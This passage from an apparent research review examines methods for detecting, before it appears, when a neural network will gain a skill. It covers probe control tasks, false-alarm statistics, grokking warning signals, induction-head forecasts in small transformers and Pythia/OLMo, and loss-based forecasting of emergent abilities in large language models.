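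Working backwards from the finished network can also make a structure seem to form later than it did. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training, and that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at others. A researcher who follows only the heads that matter at the end may miss an earlier version of the same circuit.

### What a probe can establish

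A probe can find an answer that the network doesn't use. The answer may be left over from earlier processing, or it may be easy to work out from the input, which the activations still contain. The probe may also have memorised its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. In their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags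 but 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. Checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a probe might improve during training only because words become easier to identify. Researchers who want to find out when a representation formed therefore need to run the control task at every checkpoint.

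Control tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. Random labels are easier to memorise if the activations make words easy to identify, so the control score partly reflects the network.

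A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers transfer them. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

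An untrained network is another baseline, because nothing a probe reads from it can result from training. Billa notes that probes for comparing two numbers can score highly even with random weights, so their scores of 94 to 97% just before the skill's onset are little evidence of hidden learning. Researchers can also test how much of the answer is available from the text alone. For sentences whose moral meaning depends on several words, Reblitz-Richardson gave a simple classifier only the words, and it scored 63%. In a harder test, the probe was trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words.

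The probe and the network must also be scored the same way. Billa scored probes on single tokens but the networks on whole answers. Just before the smallest network learned to add two-digit numbers, the probe got 75% of tokens right and the network got 43% of answers right. Because these sums have two or three digits, the probe would get between 42% (0.75³) and 56% (0.75²) of whole answers right if its errors were independent, so much of its lead could come from the scoring. For copying five symbols, the same calculation puts the probe at 35% of whole answers, while the network got none right, so a gap remains after the correction.

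In grokking experiments, the probe's training data shouldn't include answers that were left out of the network's training data. Chou and colleagues therefore trained their probes on the same problems as the network and tested them on the same held-out problems.

### Testing whether the network uses the structure

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, does this with the direction that a probe has found. If h is a list of activations and w is that direction, the altered activations are

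h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Ablation removes the component along a direction w from the model's activations. If performance then drops, the model probably relied on the information in that component, although the removal may have damaged something else. If performance doesn't drop, the model may have a second copy of the information. Activation patching instead swaps activations between inputs.

Removing a component is a poor test before a skill has appeared, because it can't lower a score already at chance. Trott gives an example in *How a model got its weights*, from Pythia models learning to distinguish word meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Some attention heads began to attend to the clarifying word just as the models' representations began to match human judgements. Disabling these heads did more damage than disabling random ones, but it had no effect early in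 training, when the models had no ability to lose. The damage was only partial, particularly in larger models, where other heads could do similar work. This is evidence that the heads contribute to the skill, but it can't show that they were working before the skill appeared.

To find a working circuit in a network that still fails, researchers have to remove whatever hides it. Nanda and colleagues did this by keeping only the five frequencies, which improved the answers. Researchers can also move parts between checkpoints. If an encoder from an early checkpoint works inside the finished network, it was already good at that checkpoint. A failure is much weaker evidence that the encoder was bad, because the two checkpoints may represent the same information along different directions.

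Freezing part of a network at an early checkpoint tests whether that part is already good enough for the rest to learn from. Billa instead froze layers during the first 1,000 steps, when RankMe collapses. In the smallest network, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it, and Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

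The table lists what a positive result at an early checkpoint establishes, in terms of the four events that "structure" can hide.

| Test | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| A probe beats its control task and an untrained network | Information is decodable |
| Removing the information makes the right answer less probable | The network uses the information, so at least part of a circuit works |
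| Patching changes the output as predicted | Later layers respond to the information, so at least part of a circuit works |
| The answers improve when only the circuit remains | A working circuit |
| Steering, an unusual prompt or a part from the finished network produces the right output | A skill that researchers can draw out |
| The skill still develops after researchers freeze the structure | The structure is good enough to learn from, but the skill may need more training |
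| The model succeeds when given the task in the ordinary way | Unaided skill |

None of these tests shows that the structure caused the skill to develop. To show that, researchers have to encourage or suppress the structure during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention.

### Selection bias and false alarms

Ecologists found another problem when they looked for warning signals in records of past collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that collapsed purely by chance, without worsening conditions. The usual signals appeared more often than they should have in the populations that had collapsed. A population that collapses by chance has often drifted far from its equilibrium first, and a slow drift can raise the variance and the correlation between measurements.

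The fallacy is to confuse how often a signal precedes a collapse with how often a collapse follows the signal. A forecaster needs the second rate to judge an alarm, and calculating it requires cases in which nothing collapsed. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias because researchers can count every outcome. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo a critical transition.

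*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that simulation and laboratory studies judge warning signals after the fact, whereas a wildlife manager doesn't know whether a population is about to crash. Retrospective studies of neural networks can go wrong in the same way, because a developer halfway through a training run doesn't know whether a sudden gain is coming.

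Even an accurate signal produces mostly false alarms if the capability is rare. Suppose 2% of training runs develop a certain capability, and a signal appears in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 develop the capability and 18 of these raise an alarm. Of the remaining 980 runs, 49 also raise one. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are true. In general, if p is the share of runs that develop the capability, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

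share of alarms that are true = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If half of all runs developed the capability, 95% of the same signal's alarms would be correct. A test set with many runs that develop the capability can therefore make a signal look far more useful than it would be in practice.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a signal on 17 runs, of which five grokked. With a low threshold, the signal appeared in all five, but also in 11 of the other 12. With a higher threshold, it appeared in only two of the five and in three of the other 12, so 40% of alarms were true. If only 2% of runs grokked, the same detection and false alarm rates would make only about 3% of alarms true. Because of the false alarms, the paper instead uses a rule that requires a sustained relative change.

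The false alarm rate also has to be measured per run. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checkpoints would raise at least one false alarm in 99% of runs. Counting by checkpoint can also overstate the false alarm rate, because an alarm just before the event counts as false. *Trait-space Monitoring* therefore distinguishes early alarms from alarms in runs that never become misaligned.

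### A minimum design

A sound claim that structure came first requires researchers to:

1. State which of the four events they are comparing, and score the behaviour as finely as the structure.
2. Choose the measure, thresholds and smoothing before they train the test runs.
3. Measure both events at the same checkpoints, spaced closely enough for the lead to cover several of them.
4. Use at least five new seeds, preferably ten, and vary when the skill arrives.
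5. Compare any probe with control tasks and an untrained network.
6. Change the structure during training while keeping everything else the same.

Testing whether the structure gives warning also requires runs in which the skill never develops. Ten such runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 such runs without a false alarm.

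Few studies meet all of these requirements. Work on modular addition provides the best evidence that a working circuit can precede the unaided skill, but Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from the finished network. Chen and colleagues changed the structure during training and dated both events by the same rule, but used only three seeds. Howe's forecasts of induction come closest to the standard for a warning. Howe fixed the rules before training the test runs, included runs in which the skill could not develop, and reported lead times and false alarms together. However, the forecasts were tested on only one skill in small models.

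Studies that only probe saved checkpoints can establish when information becomes decodable, provided they include the baselines. According to Howe, no public collection of language model checkpoints includes runs in which training blocked a skill. Such runs are possible, even with larger models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and removed knowledge related to biological hazards. A similar set of models, with checkpoints saved throughout training, could show how often a proposed signal appears when the skill never does.

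## Warning signals tested on small networks

Researchers have tried most of the proposed warning signals on grokking, because the runs need little compute and the networks take a long time to generalise. A signal could show whether a network will generalise, when it will, or both. Several signals have risen before nearly every case of grokking examined. But some also rise in networks that never generalise, and some rise at about the same step no matter how long the network takes to generalise. The strictest test so far was on a different skill, continuing repeated sequences.

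### The training loss and its curvature

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues made an early proposal for predicting grokking from the training loss alone. They noticed that the loss oscillated in networks that later grokked, and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly it oscillated in the first few epochs. They conjectured that the oscillations reflect the shape of the loss around the network's path during training. If so, developers could stop runs that were unlikely to grok. The method predicts whether a network will grok, but not when. High learning rates also make the loss oscillate more without leading directly to grokking.

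Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured curvature by testing whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from a checkpoint, Xu took a training step on one batch of examples and then a step on another. Xu then returned to the checkpoint and trained on the two batches in the opposite order. If the slope of the loss varies nearby, the two orders lead to different weights, just as walking east and then north on a globe leads to a different place from walking north and then east.

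Let θ_AB and θ_BA be the weights at the end of the two paths, g_A and g_B the slopes for the two batches, and η the step size. Xu's measure, the commutator defect, is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

For example, suppose a network has one weight and both slopes are 1. If the slope for A changes at a rate of 1 as the weight moves, and the slope for B at a rate of 3, then D is 2. If neither slope changes, D is 0. But D also depends on the size of the slopes. If both shrink to 0.1 and their rates of change stay the same, D rises to 20, although the loss is no more curved. Slopes do shrink once a network has fitted its training examples. The curvature may shrink too, so it is unclear how much the smaller slopes contribute to the rise that Xu observed.

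Xu expects the defect to rise early because of how the weights move. In these networks, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation in the attention weights over training. According to Xu, curvature builds up in the other directions during the plateau until the network escapes towards the general solution.

Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, and they learned to generalise on four of them. In all 12 runs on those four, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen problems reached 90%. On the two operations where the networks never grokked, the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold. Xu therefore describes the rise as necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

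In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu extended the experiment to two other tasks. SCAN requires a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires it to track how many brackets are open. The defect gave a warning in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and never crossed its threshold in the other. On all three tasks, the lead time followed a power law:

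lead time ∝ (grokking step)^α

The exponent α was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. An exponent above 1 means the warning covers a larger share of the run when the run is slower. At the lowest learning rates, the defect rose in the first 3 to 5% of the time before grokking.

Such long warnings say little about timing, as runs that differ only in their seed show.

| Task | Defect crosses threshold | Network groks |
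|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 200 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 16,000 |

An alarm unrelated to grokking could produce a similar power law. Suppose an alarm always sounded at step 1,000. The SCAN runs grokked between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so its lead time would range from 700 to 114,000 steps. A power law through those two extremes has an exponent of 1.21, close to the 1.18 that Xu found. The real alarms on SCAN all came between steps 700 and 3,000, so most of the variation in lead time comes from the grokking step.

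The follow-up also reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. A false positive would be a control in which the defect crossed its threshold, and the paper doesn't report how many controls did so.

Xu's interventions provide some evidence about what causes grokking. On modular arithmetic, networks didn't grok when Xu suppressed the part of each update that pointed away from the main directions in which the weights had moved. Artificially increasing the defect had no effect. Movement in the other directions therefore seems necessary for grokking, but extra curvature alone isn't enough.

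The other two tasks responded differently to extra curvature. On Dyck, a single push that increased the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, mild noise helped, but a large push kept the network from grokking in the time allowed. Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because full suppression confines a network with hundreds of thousands of weights to a few dozen directions at most, which could hinder almost any learning.

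### Signals from activations and answers

Other signals track how a network represents problems or how its answers change. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups unseen problems by their correct answer and compares the distances between groups with the spread inside them:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of problems from their own group's centre

The name stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. Golwala computes the ratio from the activations just before the last layer and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The ratio should rise early if the network learns to group problems correctly before its last layer can make full use of the groups. Chou and colleagues' critical dimension is based on a similar idea.

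On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before 95% accuracy in all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps. In a single run on composing rearrangements of five objects, it came 14,800 steps early, out of 20,200. In a separate experiment, Golwala checked accuracy on unseen problems 200 steps after the alarm.

| Alarm | Accuracy 200 steps later | Accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 35% | 4,800 |
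| 4,000 | 32% | 5,200 |
| 4,400 | 37% | 5,100 |
| 3,900 | 7% | 5,900 |
| 3,500 | 99% | 3,700 |

Guessing would score about 1%. In all five runs, an alarm set at 5% accuracy would have sounded no more than 200 steps after ILDR's alarm. Much of ILDR's lead is the time accuracy takes to climb from a low but visible level to 95%. Computing ILDR also requires unseen problems with known answers, and anyone who has those can monitor accuracy directly.

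The lead disappeared when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the problems instead of 20% or 30%. Golwala attributes this to the groups forming at the same time as the network generalises when data is plentiful. But those networks grokked at about step 3,000, and the alarm can't sound before then because it uses step 3,000 as its baseline. The false alarm rate is unknown because the seed tests included no runs that failed to grok.

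The residual in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* requires only training problems. The researchers record the log-probability of the right answer on each of 100 fixed problems and summarise each set of 100 values with 19 numbers. For each window of 500 steps, they fit a linear rule that predicts how those numbers change. The residual is the rule's error relative to the size of the numbers. It should be small while the network changes steadily and rise when the network starts producing answers in a new way, even if it still gets every training problem right.

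The researchers raised an alarm when the residual exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows, a rule of thumb they did not tune on the test runs. Of the five held-out runs that grokked, four had an alarm beforehand and one had an alarm afterwards. Of the 12 that did not grok, six also had alarms. The median lead was 1,068 steps, but with only four successes, the 95% interval runs from 142 to 2,426. On a second set of 16 runs, five of which grokked, the same rule raised no alarms. Over both sets, it gave warning in four of the ten runs that grokked and false alarms in six of the 23 that did not.

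Some of these false alarms might have been very early warnings. Every run ended by step 6,000, but the researchers report that some networks without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm isn't clearly a mistake if the network could have developed the skill in a longer run.

After training, the total size of the weights distinguished grokking runs from others much better than the residual did. In random pairs with one run of each kind, comparing the largest weight size reached correctly identifies the grokking run 98% of the time. Comparing the largest residual does so 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But weight size may only reflect how much weight decay each run used. When both signals were used as alarms during training and tuned to the same false alarm rate, the residual caught three of four runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while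 weight size never triggered an alarm.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no answers at all. Yang attaches a clustering model to the network's activations, without letting it affect the network's training. The model assumes that the activations form ten clusters of equal width, and it adjusts both the width and the cluster centres to fit. Yang's bifurcation ratio is equivalent to

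ratio = variance of the activations in their widest direction / variance that the model assumes within a cluster

Cluster centres that start together stay together if the ratio is below 1, but separate if it is above 1, because any small difference between them grows. Yang expects this to be an early sign because the activations have to spread out before they can form useful groups. The bifurcation occurs in the clustering model, not in the network, whereas ecologists look for critical slowing down in the system itself.

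Yang tested the ratio on modular addition, with three seeds for each combination of settings. The table shows the average step for each event.

| Weight decay | Share of problems used in training | Ratio passes 1 | Network groks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |

The ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs, including the three unsuccessful ones. In most of the 12 successful runs, this was thousands of steps before grokking. The unsuccessful runs ended with a higher average ratio than any group of successful ones.

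Yang interprets the crossing as the point where a network becomes eligible to grok, and uses weight decay to estimate when it will grok. Across six levels of weight decay, the delay was roughly proportional to (weight decay)^−1.23, so halving the weight decay made the delay about 2.3 times as long. This estimate could be useful, but it relies on the weight decay, which developers choose before training starts, and the ratio itself adds little to it.

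The lottery in the title refers to another experiment, in which Yang trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a finished Pythia model and measured the purity of each feature. To calculate purity, take the 100 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and find the share that belong to their most common part of speech. Features that ranked in the top tenth after 5% of the autoencoder's training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. The early ranking did forecast final purity, but this result concerns the tool researchers use to examine a language model rather than a skill the model gains.

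Yang also monitored image networks whose training had been disturbed. The ratio diverged from a healthy run's by epoch 2, about eight epochs before accuracy did. Final accuracy was far below the healthy run's in one case and above it in another, so the divergence alone didn't show whether training had gone wrong. Yang used one seed per condition and chose the thresholds afterwards.

### Grokking forecasts that failed

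Howe tested several grokking signals more strictly, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe held the weights at a fixed size or encouraged a particular internal structure. These interventions changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100. Howe chose thresholds on one set of runs, scored them on another and allowed false alarms in at most 5% of runs where the network never generalised.

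For the digit images, a forecast that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in runs that had formed the wrong structure. But it failed when Howe applied it to runs with fixed weight sizes, because it relied on weight size to avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of task-related structure still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere.

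Howe fixed the forecast by using the range of weight sizes that earlier experiments had shown allow a network to grok. The new rule raised an alarm only if the task structure was present and the weights were within that range. It gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed none of the runs that grokked.

On modular arithmetic, no signal met the 5% limit. Some networks formed the complete structure but never generalised, because they were blocked for another reason. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. Thresholds fitted to either modular arithmetic or the digit images also failed on the other.

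Howe could not confirm the most impressive result, a lead of 34,200 steps that a measure requiring no labels had given in a first validation. In new runs, the measure raised alarms when the network never generalised, and Howe found that it was mostly detecting the intervention applied to the run. The other signals haven't been through a comparable test, with interventions and with runs that form the right structure but stay blocked from generalising.

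### Forecasting when a model learns induction

Howe then studied induction, for which researchers already knew a likely precursor, the previous-token head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language in which passages recurred at varying distances.

The warning was triggered when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe measured the copying skill by how much better the model predicted the second copy of a random sequence than it would without copying. The skill's onset was the step where this advantage reached 2 nats and stayed there for two evaluations.

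The alarm came before the skill in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975. That is about 15% of the time the models took to learn induction. Runs with earlier alarms also gained the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the two orders match exactly).

For comparison, Howe also tested an alarm that went off when the training loss fell below a threshold, chosen with hindsight to give the best result. This alarm ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the skill had appeared. A rank correlation doesn't show whether a rule forecasts the event or detects it as it happens, so Howe reports the lead time too.

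The forecasts were also fairly precise. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the skill appeared within it in all 15 others. That 300-step interval is much narrower than the 1,750-step spread of onsets across all 30 seeds. The alarm therefore gave information about individual runs, though someone who knew the settings could already have predicted the approximate time.

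### Runs in which the skill can't develop

To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, so induction would not have helped them. Five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. None of the 15 triggered an alarm.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. It didn't, because outside repeated passages the next token in this language depended only on the current one, so looking at the previous token was useful only for copying. In real text, the previous token helps with many other things, so the test was easier than it would be for an ordinary language model.

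Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous token also affects what comes next, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. All ten blocked models trained on this language formed the head and raised false alarms between steps 650 and 4,400.

A combined signal solved the problem. It appears when the head has formed and the model's outputs show the first signs of copying at the same evaluation. Howe set this rule before training the models. The signal produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and came before the skill in the ten successful ones, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It also ranked all ten successful runs in the correct order.

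Neither half of the signal was reliable alone. In the first language, the timing of early copying did not predict when the full skill would arrive, and in the second, early copying gave brief false alarms in two runs. The combined signal is not purely internal, because it includes a small improvement in the outputs. It can therefore warn only that a skill already present in weak form is about to become strong.

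Howe observed no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when counting the appropriate signal for each language. With that sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The share of alarms that are correct would also depend on how common the skill is.

### Blind tests and the 84% rule

Howe next tested the forecasts on settings not used to develop them. For each test, Howe recorded the complete rule in a public repository, then trained new models and scored them once.

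| What changed | Forecasts that were correct | Median lead | Blocked runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| A new language of the first type | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

Howe had warned that the rule's fixed interval was the part most likely to fail in new settings, because grokking thresholds had transferred so badly. The interval held in both tests because neither much changed how long models took to learn induction. It would have been wrong with a halved learning rate or batch size, which more than doubled the gap between the head forming and the skill appearing.

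The gap remained a fairly constant share of the total time. Across 80 runs, covering both languages and all the settings tried, the alarm typically came at 84.3% of the time to onset. The middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 74% to 90%. The forecast is then simply

onset ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a blind test too. In all five runs at a learning rate not used before, the skill arrived within the predicted interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. None of the blocked runs raised an alarm.

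The proportional rule works in more settings, but it is less precise. If the alarm sounds at step 5,500, the rule predicts onset between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That interval is more than four times as wide as the fixed interval and not much narrower than the whole spread across seeds in the original experiment. The rule therefore helps most when developers don't already know roughly how long the skill will take to appear.

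A proportional gap is unsurprising if a lower learning rate slows every part of learning equally, but this doesn't explain why the alarm comes at 84%. Howe hypothesizes that other patterns in the data compete with induction for influence over the weights. When a language had too many other patterns to learn, the network learned induction late or not at all within the allotted steps. The 84% figure may differ for other skills or architectures.

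This is the strongest evidence that an internal change can forecast a skill in an individual run, but it covers only one skill, and researchers had worked out the circuit behind that skill years earlier. Without that work, nobody would have known to track the previous-token head or how to build a language that would mislead it. The models in the main experiments had one or two layers and learned artificial languages. Howe designed, trained and scored all the runs alone, and stored the advance predictions in a personal repository, not with a third party. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

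### The order of events in Pythia and OLMo

Howe also checked whether the previous-token head comes first in language models trained by other organisations, and it did in all seven cases. Five were series of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The other two were models from two generations of OLMo, a family developed by the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Tokens of training | Previous-token score | Advantage from copying |
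|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 nats |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats |

At these checkpoints, the head had passed the alarm threshold of 0.10, but the advantage from copying was still below its threshold of 2 nats. By the next Pythia checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, that advantage had jumped to 9.7 nats and the score for induction heads had risen from 0.02 to 0.93. The first part of the circuit therefore formed before the skill, while the later part appeared at the same checkpoint as the skill.

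The size of the lead is much less certain than the order. OLMo passed the copying threshold at 12 billion tokens and OLMo-2 at 21 billion, but each could have gained the skill at any time since its previous checkpoint. A threshold on the loss, again chosen with hindsight, also gave some warning in Pythia, although the head came strictly earlier in four of the five series.

These checkpoints can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds. All five Pythia series gained induction at the same checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests for models with the same batch size and context length. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of the internal structure behind the skill. Its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so monitoring that ended after the first onset would have missed the decline.

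## Warning signals for large models

Howe could count false alarms because two-layer transformers are cheap to train and earlier research had already explained how induction works. A large language model costs too much to train thirty times, so its developer usually has only one run. Nobody has worked out the circuits behind skills such as finding software vulnerabilities or proving theorems, so the developer has nothing like the previous-token head to monitor. The most important new skill may also be one that nobody has thought to test for.

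Developers do have smaller models and the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them 80% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.22 and 1.61 and the loss is 0.92. A model that gave both tokens 40% would have the same loss. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

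### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues asked whether a model's loss predicts its skill better than its size does. They trained models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on a dozen English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained more briefly.

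On some benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including the MMLU exam and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right option. The flat stretch remained, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring had not caused it on those exams.

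If developers knew the threshold of loss below which a skill appears, the loss would be a very good warning signal, since they can track it throughout training. But researchers can find a threshold only with models that have already passed it. If all of a developer's models have losses above 2.2, their scores on GSM8K form a flat line, which would look the same if the threshold were 1.8 or if no model could ever learn the task. Du and colleagues also conclude that extending the trend from models with higher losses doesn't predict these skills.

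The finding that equal loss means equal skill also depends on keeping the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture the same, so the figure of 2.2 can't be applied to another company's models. Even similar models can have equal loss but different skill, as the runs of Zhao and colleagues showed.

### Moving the jump into smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), forecast sudden gains using models that still score at chance. They fine-tuned these models on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that is only prompted, and more examples raise that loss further, so even weaker models can beat chance. Snell and colleagues varied the number of examples, measured how this threshold moved, and extrapolated the trend to predict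 where a model without fine-tuning would begin to beat chance.

Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples beat chance once their pretraining loss is below 2.6, while those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples need a loss below 2.5, and those fine-tuned on 100 need one below 2.4. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.1. If this continues, a model that sees only ten examples, roughly what fits easily in a prompt, should begin to beat chance at a loss of about 2.3. Researchers can make this prediction even if no model in the experiment has reached that loss.

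Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger open models had already shown a sudden gain, fitting their curves only to smaller models. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. This is a fairly short range. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples it.

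The forecast uses only how the jump moves as the training data shrinks, so the usual objection to fine-tuning, that it may install a skill instead of revealing it, matters less here. The forecast does assume that the same trend continues down to a few examples. The method also requires a named task and a set of worked examples, so it suits a developer who is worried about a particular skill but doesn't help with skills that nobody has identified in advance.

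### Predicting scores from the training budget

For tasks on which small models already do better than chance, forecasting is easier. A common procedure has two steps: predict the loss from the amount of computation, then predict the task score from the loss. An error in the first step carries over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit the score directly to the training budget. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they find that a power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. If C is the computation used, and A and α are constants fitted for each task, this means

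−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Hu and colleagues used the same law for pass rates, with model size in place of computation. Suppose accuracy is 20% with one amount of computation and 30% with ten times as much. The negative natural logarithm of accuracy has then fallen from 1.61 to 1.20, or by about a quarter. Another tenfold increase should reduce it by a quarter again, to 0.90, which corresponds to 41% accuracy, and the next should raise accuracy to 51%.

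Krajewski and colleagues report that this direct method extrapolates better than the earlier approach, which is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about predicting benchmark scores. But a power law has no threshold. If a forecaster fitted one to a model's scores from before a bend like the one in Du and colleagues' data, it would predict continued failure, and the forecaster would have no reason to doubt it.

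### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models and argued that they are the best single guide to AI progress. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own software that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists all the values with the short labels OpenAI attached to some of them. The table gives a selection of these values. Its fourth column shows the probability the model would have to give every token to produce each loss.

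| Date | Model | Loss | Equivalent probability | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.893 | 41% | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 42% | Useful programmer |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 44% | Cybersecurity expert |
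| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% | None |

Pachocki's main example of a sudden gain comes from an internal OpenAI evaluation in which models attempt unsolved mathematics problems. According to 日本時事新聞, groundbreaking results began arriving one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such gains when the loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where the equivalent probability is about 50%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Pachocki admits to not knowing what the new capabilities will be and says that current tests may not cover them.

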